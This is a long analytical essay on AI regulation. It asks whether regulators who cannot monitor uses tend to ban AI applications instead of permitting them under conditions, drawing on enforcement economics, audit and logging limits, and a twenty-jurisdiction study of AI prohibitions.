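# Monitoring capacity and the choice between permitting and prohibiting AI uses

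## The question and the terms it needs

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) must decide which uses of a system to allow and which to forbid, often without seeing how people use it. For example, a fashion retailer might use an image generator to show one model in forty dresses, while someone else uses the same tool to make a naked picture of a classmate. Both upload a photo of a real person and type an instruction about clothing. The difference is whether the person pictured consented, and the file doesn't show that. Suppose the regulator knows only the tool's website, company name and prices.

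The usual advice is to regulate the applications and consequences of general-purpose AI systems rather than their technical design. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues for this because people can use the same system for vastly different purposes. The advice seems sound, but it depends on the regulator being able to observe applications. What a regulator does, and should do, when it can't observe them is a separate question.

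### Three responses and what they demand

An absolute ban forbids an activity without exceptions. Nobody may offer the generator, so the retailer loses it along with everyone else. Indonesia and Malaysia came close to this when they temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026. Conditional permission allows an activity only if the company or user meets stated conditions, such as safeguards, audits or reports. The company might have to filter out nudity and open its records to an inspector. The regulator can also make no rule, which leaves victims to seek a remedy afterwards under general privacy or harassment law.

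*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) divides AI prohibitions more finely, into absolute bans, conditional bans, moratoria and restrictions. A conditional ban is usually a conditional permission phrased as a prohibition ("no one may, unless"), and a moratorium is a ban with a time limit. The paper also sorts prohibitions by target, which matters more for monitoring because compliance is checked differently for each target. A rule against a capability (no generator may be able to produce nudity) requires a test before release. A rule against a use (no one may undress a person without consent) requires someone to monitor conduct. A rule against an outcome can't be enforced until someone reports harm and liability is assigned.

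Debates often leave out the middle option. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, complained that American discussion of risky foreign technology, such as a Chinese AI model or app, is too often only about whether to ban it (CNAS, 2025). Policymakers who are unwilling to accept the drawbacks of a ban then do nothing.

Whether conditions are a real option depends on what the regulator can find out. Monitoring capacity is a regulator's ability to notice when someone breaks a rule, either directly or through others such as victims, competitors and journalists. A small agency may rely mostly on these others. Enforcement capacity is monitoring capacity plus the staff, legal powers and penalties needed to act on a breach. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to police international AI agreements, covers detection but leaves open what response would deter a violator.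 A regulator can easily be able to notice breaches but lack the powers to act on them. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), by staff of NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, quotes Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution on what many agencies lack: the authority to make companies retain data, code and models, the authority to subpoena them, the technical ability to audit, and the legal authority to set rules for their use.

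Enforcement involves two costs. The finding cost is what an enforcer spends to discover a breach, and the proving cost is what it spends to establish that breach before a court or authority. For a ban on the generator, the finding cost is about that of a web search. For a rule that allows the generator with consent, it is far higher, because the enforcer must trace the person in each picture and ask whether they consented. In an economic model, this difference can make the cruder rule, here the ban, better.

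Verification means checking a claim of compliance against evidence that does not rest on the claimant's word. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) says that monitoring yields evidence of what a system did, while verification establishes that the evidence is trustworthy. If the company reports each month that its filter stopped 99 percent of undressing requests, the regulator does not have verification until someone else has run the test.

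### Who else can look

A regulator with few staff can borrow other people's eyes. Three arrangements for doing so recur in AI policy.

A third-party audit is an examination of a system or company by someone who is neither the company nor the regulator. An auditor with good access can run thousands of undressing requests through the generator, read the filter's code and interview the people who maintain it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits of leading AI developers on four assurance levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, and the auditor can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. They put the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. Some of them work at organizations that perform such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so the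 low grade deserves some weight. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company alters the model or users change their habits. A regulator can therefore learn from an audit about the product at the time of the test, but much less about what a particular customer asked for a month later. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay from around the time of the October 2023 US executive order on AI, found no federal agency well placed to do the audits and thought the independence of private auditors was notoriously hard to secure.

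Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model, counted in arithmetic operations, or the chips that do the work. Compute reporting is a duty to tell an authority about large training runs, large chip holdings or large cloud customers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, and that a compute threshold can give early warning by prompting a risk assessment beforehand, while burdening only the few companies able to train at that scale. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that these thresholds attach no duty to what happens when people run the model. Regulators must also take the training figures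 on trust, since according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) no regime has an independent technical means of checking them. Compute reporting is close to useless for the image generator, because the retailer and the abuser use the same trained model and the training figure is therefore the same for both. A small undressing tool would also fall far below either threshold.

Model-side logging means the company running the model keeps records of requests and outputs. It gives the closest view of individual uses. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a full log of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) holds the prompts, the web pages it took in, its reasoning traces and planned actions, and its final outputs. For the generator, a log would show that an account uploaded a photo and asked for nudity, but not whether the person in the photo agreed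 or where the picture went next.

Providers also keep logs for only a limited time. Ansari reports, from vendor documents of May 2026, that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers a zero-retention option, while Google's standard period is 90 days. Article 19 of the EU AI Act, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), will require providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, though an ordinary image generator would probably fall outside that category. Longer retention requires more storage and, more seriously, reduces privacy, because the logs include every innocent customer's requests.

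The larger weakness is that the company being monitored holds the logs. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing deployed AI models and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but that they are ready only where the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. A site whose business is making fake nude images of real people controls any logs it keeps, and it may keep none.

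All three arrangements are much less effective for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that copies spread through both mainstream hosting platforms and dark-web forums. Developers can embed a watermark in the weights to help trace where a copy came from after an incident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives hosting platforms the main responsibility for oversight, but acknowledges that use restrictions do not reliably survive when someone modifies a model and uploads it again. Anyone can inspect public weights, so outsiders may come to know the model itself better than they know a closed one, but they still cannot see who is using it for what.

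### Two claims that need different evidence

People who connect weak monitoring with bans may be making either of two claims. The descriptive claim is that regulators with weak monitoring capacity ban a whole activity because they cannot tell its good instances from its bad ones. The normative claim is that regulators should permit only what they can verify. Either claim could be true without the other. Regulators might ban activities they cannot monitor and be wrong to do so, or they might usually leave such activities legal when they should ban them.

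The AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023) openly states something close to the normative claim. The institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, wants "easily administrable, bright-line rules" and would make companies prove their systems harmless, as drug makers must, so that the task does not fall to under-resourced agencies. It distrusts regimes that rely mainly on audits, especially audits by the company or its contractors. But it would ban some uses outright on different grounds, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and fully automated hiring, because it considers them incompatible with human rights. That reason would hold even if regulators could monitor every system perfectly, so the list as a whole is not evidence about monitoring capacity.

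If the descriptive claim is right, we should expect regulators who cannot check compliance with conditions to ban the same technology more often than regulators who can. We should also expect bans to follow failed attempts at conditional rules, and to loosen once somebody finds a workable check. Officials should mention enforcement when they explain bans, but the timing and reversal of bans are better evidence than these explanations, because a legislator has reasons to talk about protecting children whatever the actual motive.

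A regulator with weak monitoring capacity could be expected to do nothing about as readily as to impose a ban. A list of bans by such regulators is therefore little evidence for the claim without a count of the times they made no rule at all. Enforcement after the ban is also relevant, because a regulator that chose a ban because breaches are easy to find would presumably go on to find some. If nobody checks for breaches, that suggests the regulator had another motive.

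The normative claim depends on the size of the benefits and harms, as some invented figures show. Suppose people make 1,000 edits with the generator. Of these, 950 are fashion pictures worth one unit each, and 50 undress someone, at a harm of 30 units each. With no rule, the balance is 950 − 1,500 = −550. A ban that everyone obeys brings it to zero. Conditional permission that stops a share *d* of the abuse without affecting the fashion pictures gives 950 − 1,500(1 − *d*), which is better than the ban once *d* passes about 37 percent. A condition that stops only half the abuse would therefore still be better than the ban. If the harm were 300 units per edit, the condition would have to stop about 94 percent of the abuse, which is much closer to "permit only what you can verify."

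The calculation also assumes that the ban works. If half the abuse moves to a site abroad, the balance under a ban at the original 30 units is −750, which is worse than having no rule. Many people would refuse to measure humiliation and dress sales on the same scale, and the figures are not evidence about any real tool. They are useful for identifying the facts in dispute: how bad the harm is, how much of it an imperfect check prevents, and where users go after a ban.

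Bans need verification too. An outsider cannot readily confirm that a firm has deleted a model, because anyone with access can copy the weights quickly. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that deletion orders and bans on use depend on the firm's own sworn certification unless an authority can check independently. A regulator that bans a use because it cannot verify compliance with a permit may therefore be unable to verify compliance with the ban. One possible response is to require that permitted activity take place where inspectors can see it. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, describes a regime that would confine large clusters of AI chips to monitored data centers.

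### Rival explanations and four questions

Limited monitoring capacity is only one possible reason for a ban. *An anatomy of digital technology bans* (Iglesias Keller and Appelman, 2026) treats bans primarily as regulatory discourse, meaning the narratives, justifications and disputes that shape regulation, and distinguishes three types. The first is geopolitical, and the 2024 US law against TikTok fits this type because it was based on the app's Chinese ownership. The second aims to protect vulnerable populations, as Australia's rule keeping under-16s off social media does. The third is the public interest ban, which would probably include a city's ban on police face recognition.

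Each type supplies a motive that even a government with excellent monitoring could have. Washington might object to TikTok's owner even if it could inspect every server. These motives can also combine with weak monitoring, since a government may distrust a foreign company partly because it cannot inspect the servers. Iglesias Keller and Appelman add that bans communicate authority, sovereignty and democratic control, which would explain a ban that nobody polices. They also observe that bans are rarely complete, so classifying a measure as absolute requires checking its text for exceptions.

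Four questions help to tell these explanations apart in a given case.

1. What did someone have to observe in order to notice a breach? For the generator, it was the tool's existence under a ban and the subject's consent under a conditional rule.
2. Who could observe it? The answer may be the regulator, an auditor, the company, a victim, or no one.
3. Which rule did the regulator choose, and for what stated reason? A stated reason is evidence of how officials wished to justify the rule, and it may or may not be why they adopted it.
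4. What followed? This covers breaches found and penalties imposed, and also the lawful uses that disappeared.

The last question is the hardest to answer because a ban can make its own effects difficult to observe. Tech Policy Press' *The TikTok Ban Paradox* argues that platform restrictions push users into workarounds and fragment oversight, making their behavior harder to govern. If visible use of an undressing tool falls after a ban, the abusers may have stopped, or they may have downloaded a model and continued at home.

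## Why a ban can be the cheapest rule to enforce

Suppose a town wants less liquor sold on Sundays. It could tax Sunday sales or ban them. A tax would still let people who badly want a bottle buy one, but it is harder to enforce. A shopkeeper can enter Sunday's sales in Saturday's books, and an inspector would have to go through the accounts to find out. Under a ban, the inspector only needs to drive past the shop. A passer-by who sees the shop open can also complain, but could hardly tell whether it had paid its tax.

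The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer used this example in 2001 to introduce a short model of why governments so often forbid or cap an activity that most economists would rather tax. They argued that breaches of a blunt rule often cost less to find. Two existing explanations were that established firms favor such rules because they keep newcomers out, and that voters consider some activities immoral. Neither accounts for a hunting season, which applies to all hunters equally and still lets them hunt.

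### Three ranges of enforcement

The enforcer in the model may be an official hoping for promotion or a private person, such as a competitor or an annoyed neighbor. This enforcer gains A from each proven breach and doesn't care whether the activity was worth having. Proving a breach costs c under either rule. Finding one is free under a ban but costs K under the finer rule, which is a tax in the original.

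Glaeser and Shleifer wrote about polluting firms, but their reasoning can be applied to the image generator with invented numbers. Suppose each user does 5 units of harm, 30 percent of users gain 10 from the tool, and the rest gain 1. Without enforcement, everyone keeps using it, and the average net benefit per user is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 − 5 = −1.3. A ban that everyone obeys raises this to 0. A charge of 5 would drive away the users who gain only 1 and keep the others, raising it to 0.3 × (10 − 5) = 1.5. The charge is therefore the best option, provided somebody enforces it.

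Whether somebody brings a case depends on A. If K is 4 and c is 2, a case under the ban is worth bringing only if A exceeds 2, and a case under the finer rule only if A exceeds 6.

| Enforcer's gain A | Ban | Finer rule | Best available choice | Balance per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Unenforced | Unenforced | No rule | −1.3 |
| Between 2 and 6 | Enforced | Unenforced | Ban | 0 |
| Above 6 | Enforced | Enforced | Finer rule | 1.5 |

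So moderately weak enforcement favors a ban, but very weak enforcement favors no rule. Below 2, a ban would go unenforced and leave the balance unchanged at −1.3, so the government gains nothing by writing one. If the model is right, the claim that weak regulators ban what they cannot monitor does not hold for the weakest regulators, and bans should be most common among regulators of middling capacity. A researcher who compared only strong regulators with middling ones would find more bans among the weaker group, while one who compared middling regulators with very weak ones would find fewer among the weaker group.

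The boundaries also depend on the technology, so one agency can sensibly ban one use and license another. For example, an agency whose A is 4 can enforce only the ban when the finding cost is 4. If a new detection method cuts that cost to 1, the upper boundary drops from 6 to 3 and the agency can enforce the finer rule. The balance rises by 1.5 per user, so the method is worth at most that much per user.

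A government could raise A by offering bounties to whistleblowers or triple damages to people who sue. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that this sometimes works, but they warn that well-rewarded enforcers bring bad cases and that courts then convict more innocent people. They also doubt that displaying licenses in shop windows would reliably show compliance, because people can forge a license or bribe the inspector, and a neighbor still can't tell whether the shop sells more than its license covers. An audit certificate on the generator's website would have the same weakness.

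Bans can be easier to enforce partly because private parties can report violations. Neighbors report illegal building, and rival fishermen report each other, because they can see the violation without inspecting anyone's accounts. Glaeser and Shleifer even suggest that a government with weak enforcement capacity could write simple prohibitions and leave private parties to enforce them. For AI, that would mean relying on journalists, parents and competitors to spot an undressing tool on sale.

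### Where AI departs from the model

Above the upper boundary, the finer rule settles at a point where some users evade the charge and some enforcers check for evaders. If every user paid, no enforcer would spend K on checking, and if no enforcer checked, no user would pay. An enforcer is indifferent about checking when the share of users who evade times (A − c) equals K, so at A = 10 half the users evade. (The 2001 text gives K/(A − c) as the share who pay, which appears to be a slip.) Users are indifferent about evading when the expected fine equals the charge, so with a fine of 20, enforcers need to check a quarter of users.

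The outcome is still ideal even though half the users cheat. An unpaid tax only leaves money with the evader instead of the government. Evaders do the same harm as payers, and the expected fine deters people who gain only 1, just as the tax would.

Most conditions that regulators attach to AI are safeguards, such as a filter, a consent check or a human reviewer, and skipping one does harm. In a version of the example where the condition is a safeguard that costs each user 2 and removes the harm entirely, the users who gain 10 contribute 8 if they comply and 10 minus the harm if they don't. With half of them evading, permission does better than the ban only if the harm from an unguarded use is below 18. At a harm of 40, the balance per user is −3.3, even though A is well above K + c and the rule counts as enforceable. A would have to exceed 21 instead of 6 to reduce evasion enough for permission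 to do better at that level of harm. For dangerous uses, a ban is therefore the better choice over a much wider range than Glaeser and Shleifer's formula implies.

The model also assumes that finding a breach of a ban costs nothing, which can understate the cost of enforcement. The assumption is reasonable for a high-street shop or an advertised tool, but not for a model running on someone's own computer or for the deletion orders discussed in *The Law of Stop*, where compliance is itself hard to confirm. Schwab and colleagues found that 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions they mapped name no mechanism for detecting breaches. If finding a breach of the ban costs 3 in the example, the ban works only when A exceeds 5, and the range in which it is the best choice shrinks to between 5 and 6.

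People also find ways around blunt rules. Glaeser and Shleifer mention Mexican banks that used elaborate swap contracts with foreign partners to keep borrowing abroad after the government restricted it. They didn't think this made a complicated tax the better choice, because a government that can't stop the workaround would probably do even worse at enforcing the tax.

The welfare sums also leave out the costs of investigation and court cases, on the assumption that these are transfers as well. This makes the finer rule look better than it is, since inspectors' time is a real cost. In the original example, with A at 10 and the fine at 20, counting these costs would reduce the finer rule's figure from 1.5 to about 1.1, which would still beat the ban.

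### Small governments and weak ones

A rule can be enforceable and still not be worth setting up. Regulating has a fixed cost, because someone has to draft the rule, get it adopted and staff an office before enforcement begins. In Mulligan and Shleifer's model in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, a government regulates an activity only when the net benefit per dispute, multiplied by the number of disputes, exceeds that cost. If an office costs $2 million a year and the rule is worth $4 to each person it affects, the rule is worth setting up only if it affects more than 500,000 people.

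Mulligan and Shleifer tested this by measuring the statute books of 37 US states in kilobytes. The logarithms of population and quantity of law had a correlation of 0.88, and a state with twice the population had about 24 percent more law. The relationship held when they controlled for land area, lawyers per head, income and several other variables. Income per person made no significant difference, perhaps because regulators' wages rise with it. Larger states also adopted particular laws earlier, and Mulligan and Shleifer argue that smaller states can then copy them at lower cost.

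On this evidence, a small jurisdiction may have no AI rule simply because it is small, however rich or well run it is. By the same logic, bans should spread more easily than conditions, because a town can copy a one-line ban in an afternoon, while a permit scheme needs auditors, forms and technical staff in every place that adopts it. This prediction about bans is a conjecture, since Mulligan and Shleifer counted pages of law and did not separate bans from conditions.

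Research on construction permits suggests that an unenforced rule can do harm, whereas in Glaeser and Shleifer's model it is harmless. In *Doing business in a deals world*, Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019) compared how long a permit should take under each country's law with how long firms said it took. The median legal time across countries was 191 days, while the typical firm reported about 30. They interpret the gap as evidence of deals, in which a firm's connections, bribes or hired fixers determine the outcome and the written rule has little influence.

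They then compared the law's strictness with the share of firms reporting a "quick deal", meaning a permit in under 15 days. Overall, 100 extra days required by law went with a fall of 8 percentage points in that share, as one would expect if firms were at least partly obeying. The pattern depended on state capability, which they scored from 0 to 10. At a score of 1, roughly Sudan's level, 100 extra days went with a rise of 4 percentage points, apparently because more firms were avoiding the stricter law.

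In Sudan, the law implied 270 days for a permit in 2014, but of 108 surveyed firms that had obtained one, 101 reported a quick deal, and the median time was five days (Pritchett 2019, *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing*). Pritchett argues that an unrealistic law puts officials under unbearable pressure not to enforce it. Accommodating violators becomes normal, and the agency then struggles to break the habit, even under a more sensible law.

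Kar and colleagues stress that their regressions describe associations, not causes, and acknowledge that the form of their equation is a strong assumption. Because a construction permit is a conditional permission, their finding is better evidence against elaborate conditions in weak states than against bans. Officials can sell exemptions from a ban too, but a neighbor who sees construction under a ban can at least tell that something is wrong, whereas a building site with a permit looks like any other.

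Immordino and Pagano (2010), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement, and Corruption*, argue that a well-meaning government should set laxer standards where incomes are low and officials are corrupt. This seems to conflict with Glaeser and Shleifer's conclusion, but the results differ because of one assumption. Immordino and Pagano assume that stricter laws need more incisive and costlier enforcement, whereas for Glaeser and Shleifer a ban, the strictest rule of all, is the cheapest to enforce. Both can be right about different rules. Tightening a factory's emissions limit from 50 units to 40 makes the inspector's job harder, while closing the factory makes it easier. Which result applies to an AI rule depends on whether the stricter version would make breaches easier or harder to see.

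### How good a check has to be

The model is about which rules someone will bother to enforce. Supporting the normative claim requires comparing a ban with a permission whose conditions some people break. The example of 1,000 edits with the generator was one such comparison, using invented figures. A formula, also only an illustration, extends the comparison to any benefit and harm.

Let v be the benefit of permitting an activity and H the harm expected from misuse if nobody checks. A condition stops a share d of the misuse. Permission is then worth v − H(1 − d), and a perfect ban is worth 0, so permission is better when

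d > 1 − v/H.

If a share L of the misuse survives a ban, that ban is worth −LH, and permission is better when

d > 1 − L − v/H.

With v = 1, L = 0.4 and H = 2, the condition would have to stop more than 50 percent of misuse to beat a perfect ban, but only more than 10 percent to beat the leaky one. If H is 200 instead, those thresholds rise to 99.5 percent and 59.5 percent.

When the harm is modest, even a poor check is good enough, and insisting on verification sacrifices lawful benefits. When the harm is very large, the benefit hardly affects the result, which depends on whether the condition stops more misuse than a ban would. The principle is most persuasive here, but only where the ban holds. If 40 percent of misuse would survive a ban, a regulator who requires a safeguard to be 99.5 percent effective is comparing it with a fully effective ban that doesn't exist.

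Checking costs money, which reduces the benefit of permitting a use. If it costs 0.3 in the example, the detection rate needed to match a perfect ban rises from 50 to 65 percent when H is 2, but hardly changes when H is 200. A ban may also sacrifice less of the lawful benefit if honest users find a substitute.

The third complication, which is harder to quantify, is that the people who would get around a ban are probably much the same people who would defeat a filter. A condition that catches 60 percent of misuse may be catching only careless users, whom a ban would also have stopped. Estimating d and L from different groups of users could therefore be badly misleading.

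### Arguments for requiring verification first

In this arithmetic, a later benefit can offset any harm. But some harm can't be undone, and this is the main economic argument for caution. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that can spread through many sectors of an economy and may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology will be unable to go back. The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which might prove impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

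In this model, a planner adopts the technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the current chance of disaster, times the chance of getting stuck with the technology, times the resulting damage and lost output. The planner grows more confident as time passes without a disaster, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up. A technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption, because more capable technology can do more damage. Private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

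Taxes tailored to each sector would correct this completely. Where a government can't tailor its taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman find that it may help to prohibit use in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm, but only until the risk looks low enough.

The other main argument is that the company should produce the evidence, because it knows what data it used, what its own tests showed and which complaints it received. A regulator starts with none of this, and if it has to prove that the system is unsafe, the company gains from keeping quiet. A rule that withholds permission until the company shows that it complies gives the company a reason to disclose what it knows.

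Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when such a rule can succeed even though the regulator sees only the system's outputs, not its code or training data. They want compliant providers to choose to enter the market and non-compliant ones to choose to stay out. Providers pay a fee for a license, and how much they can earn under it depends on how their system performs on test evidence, up to a cap. Suppose the fee is 15 and the cap is 250. If a non-compliant system would pass the test at most 6 percent of the time, its provider can expect to earn no more than the fee and has no reason to apply. A compliant provider passes more often and can expect to make a profit. The regulator doesn't need to know beforehand which providers are compliant.

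They prove that a scheme of this kind exists if and only if the evidence that non-compliant systems produce forms a closed convex set, known in this field as a credal set. This requires that any random mixture of forbidden behaviors also be forbidden. Many natural rules fail this condition. Suppose a hiring tool's error rate must not exceed 10 percent for either men or women. One tool has an error rate of 14 percent for men and 4 percent for women, and another has the reverse, so both break the rule. A provider that chooses between them at random with equal probability has an error rate of 9 percent for each group and complies, without having improved either tool. If the regulator tries to prevent this by forbidding mixtures, it also excludes a single tool whose error rate really is 9 percent for both groups.

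Checklists generally have this weakness because a system is non-compliant if it fails any item, and the set of such systems is rarely convex. To address this, the regulator can forbid the mixtures, but it would lose some compliant providers. It can instead replace the checklist with a single measure, such as a weighted average of accuracy across groups, but the average may hide poor accuracy for one group.

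Singh and colleagues also tried the approach on image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. Most training photos of water birds had water in the background, so a model could learn to recognize the water instead of the birds. The license of a model trained to resist this shortcut grew to the cap of 250, while the license of an ordinarily trained model never earned back the fee of 15. The difference came from the hard photos, such as water birds on land.

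This advances the principle by showing that a regulator can shift the burden of proof without seeing inside a system. The approach works only if providers weigh their expected returns and need a license to do business, and an anonymous undressing site doesn't need one. The evidence must also cover what the rule regulates, and test queries to an image generator don't show whether the person depicted consented.

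*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) examines another difficulty with putting the burden on companies. In its model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether the product is harmful, and money spent on investigation lowers the firm's chance of success. The regulator can act only once the product is on sale, when it can investigate within a fixed budget, fine the firm if harm comes to light, or try to ban the product without proof. It makes sense for whoever can investigate more cheaply to do so. The paper suggests that this is the firm for digital platforms and algorithmic pricing, and the regulator for aircraft.

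Rules that lead the regulator to make efficient decisions leave the firm no reason to investigate. If a product of unknown harm stays on the market, evidence of harm can only bring the firm a fine. If the regulator would ban the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is, the firm could avoid the ban by producing evidence, but under the efficient rules the fine would then take all the profit. To get firms to investigate, a government has to accept some inefficiency, for example by threatening bans when the expected harm is fairly small, or by limiting fines when it is large. Threatening to refuse permission without evidence can therefore be useful even where actually refusing it would be too strict. The model is about products that are hard to modify, such as asbestos or lead paint. An AI company can often add a filter, so it faces a less stark choice.

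### Arguments against

Applying the principle sacrifices benefits when harm is modest, as the threshold shows, and it can also limit what society learns about harms. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies directly to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that society learns about risks over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this lab learning and considers what happens if harms are discovered only through use.

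Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but also does damage of 3 in each if it turns out to be harmful, and the second period has a weight of 0.9. A planner who expected to learn nothing would refuse the technology if the chance of harm exceeded one in three. If a period of full use would show whether the technology is harmful, and the planner could then withdraw it, it would be worth trying at any chance of harm up to about 49 percent. Above one in three, the planner would be accepting an expected loss in the first period in exchange for that information. Where adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that partial adoption can be best, because it reveals something about the harm and limits the amount of use that can't be undone.

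This is a good argument against demanding complete verification before any use, but it also depends on monitoring capacity. Gans assumes that the absence of bad news is reassuring, which is true only if somebody would notice the harm. A person whose classmate uses AI to turn a photo of them into a fake nude may never find out. When harm is hard to detect, a regulator could permit a tool for years and learn almost nothing. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course. The regulator first decides whether a system can be released immediately or must go through a trial in a controlled setting, and postpones the rest of the decision until the results are in. These trials, which include beta tests and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, should be better at revealing flaws in the system than at showing what strangers will do with it.

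Verification also intrudes on people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes loss of privacy among the drawbacks it uses to rank 28 ways of checking compliance. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because inspections that prove compliance can also expose a country's defenses. To verify consent, an image generator might have to collect identity documents from everyone who appears in a customer's photos, including people who never chose to deal with the company. A regulator that required this could create a database more dangerous than many of the pictures. The threshold calculation omits this harm unless someone subtracts it from v.

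Prior verification is also not the only way to make companies careful. They may take care because they expect to pay for the damage. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four things that decide whether liability after the fact or regulation beforehand works better:

- whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay for the full harm
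- whether anyone would actually sue
- what each system costs to administer

For the generator, some of these factors favor liability and others favor regulation. The company knows far more than any agency about how customers use its product, which favors liability. But a small site may have no assets worth suing for, and victims may never learn which tool someone used, which both favor regulation. Administrative cost favors liability where harm is rare, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while an inspector has to visit everyone. A large hiring-software company with known customers and enough money to pay damages is a much better candidate for liability than an anonymous website.

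A government can also combine liability with regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that the combination is generally better than either alone, because regulators don't know enough about risks and liability deters less when parties can't pay or nobody sues them. Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, compare no rule, later penalties and prior authorization for innovations that might prove harmful. If fines are unlimited, the best policy is no rule when harm is unlikely enough and later penalties otherwise. According to a summary of the same work by Figueroa and colleagues, strict authorization is best when harm is likely and fines are capped. This supports prior permission in fewer cases than the general principle does, and it fits Shavell's point about parties who can't pay.

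The last objection is political. If permission has to wait for verification, people who want a ban have a reason to keep verification weak. They can oppose the inspectors' budget, or ask for a standard of proof that no available test could meet. Where the default is permission, companies that would prefer no rule have a similar incentive, since they gain from a regulator that can't monitor them. Pritchett describes a related pattern in countries with strict laws and weak administrations, where hardly anybody asks for competent enforcement. Campaigners who have won an admirable law don't want anyone to relax it, politicians enjoy the discretion that patchy enforcement gives them, and each firm finds it easier to arrange its own exemption than to lobby for a better rule.

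Dewey, Woll and Ronconi (2021), in *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement*, argue that governments often choose weak enforcement. They point out that a real lack of capacity should be fairly constant, whereas compliance in many places changes with the political situation. Labor inspectors in Latin America appear to have become more lenient when trade opened and local firms came under pressure, and politicians in Bavaria cut inspections of small and medium-sized companies as German states competed over taxes. In these cases, politicians set the enforcer's gain A, which Glaeser and Shleifer take as given.

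This makes the descriptive claim harder to test. A researcher who finds a ban alongside a weak inspectorate can't assume the inspectorate was weak before the ban. Legislators may have banned the activity for other reasons and then seen no need to pay for inspectors. It would help to know what budget and powers the agency had before anyone proposed the ban, and whether the government had ever tried to improve them.

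## AI prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions and who watches for breaches

If regulators ban what they cannot monitor, absolute bans should be most common where nobody can catch offenders. The broadest evidence on this comes from Schwab and colleagues, who read the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions section by section and recorded how someone would detect a breach of each prohibition.

### How the researchers chose and coded the rules

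The study covers twenty jurisdictions that it calls AI middle powers, meaning places where no company has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their governments have to regulate models that somebody else built. The jurisdictions are the European Union, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia and the Pacific; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both companies' estimated compute is below the threshold.

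Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions for regional spread and for languages the team could read. They then scored each country from 0 to 10 on a mix of economic weight, military strength, computing resources, diplomatic influence, democratic institutions and participation in AI diplomacy. Scores ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France with no large gaps, so the sample is varied. It isn't random, however, and they advise against generalizing from it. The study excludes military and national security rules. It also excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so its counts omit American state and city laws such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy.

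Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites. They kept 101 instruments that either defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or contained a provision aimed at a risk specific to such models. They excluded rules about AI in general. The instruments ranged from criminal statutes to voluntary guidance and bills that had not yet passed. An AI model, Claude Opus, found provisions and suggested codes for about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the source. Outside experts then reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

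The researchers coded what each prohibition forbids, whether it has exceptions, how anyone would detect a breach and who must do the monitoring. The possible detection mechanisms included complaints, whistleblowing, audit rights, automated screening of content and supervision by a regulator. If the text named no mechanism, they entered "not specified."

Of the study's 587 records, 205 state that a jurisdiction has nothing in one of the areas examined, such as prohibitions or incident reporting. A researcher could enter such a record only after completing the search and finding no relevant provision in any instrument. Most inventories of AI law list only what exists, so a country without a rule looks the same as a country nobody examined. Testing the descriptive claim requires data on countries without rules as well as those with them. South Africa, the extreme case, had nothing in any area,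 and its one candidate, a draft national policy, was never adopted.

Where the team found no rules, it may have missed some, because it lacked good Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean and relied on machine translation with extra checks. The absences also apply to whole areas of governance, so they don't show how many governments considered a particular use, such as companion chatbots, and decided against any rule.

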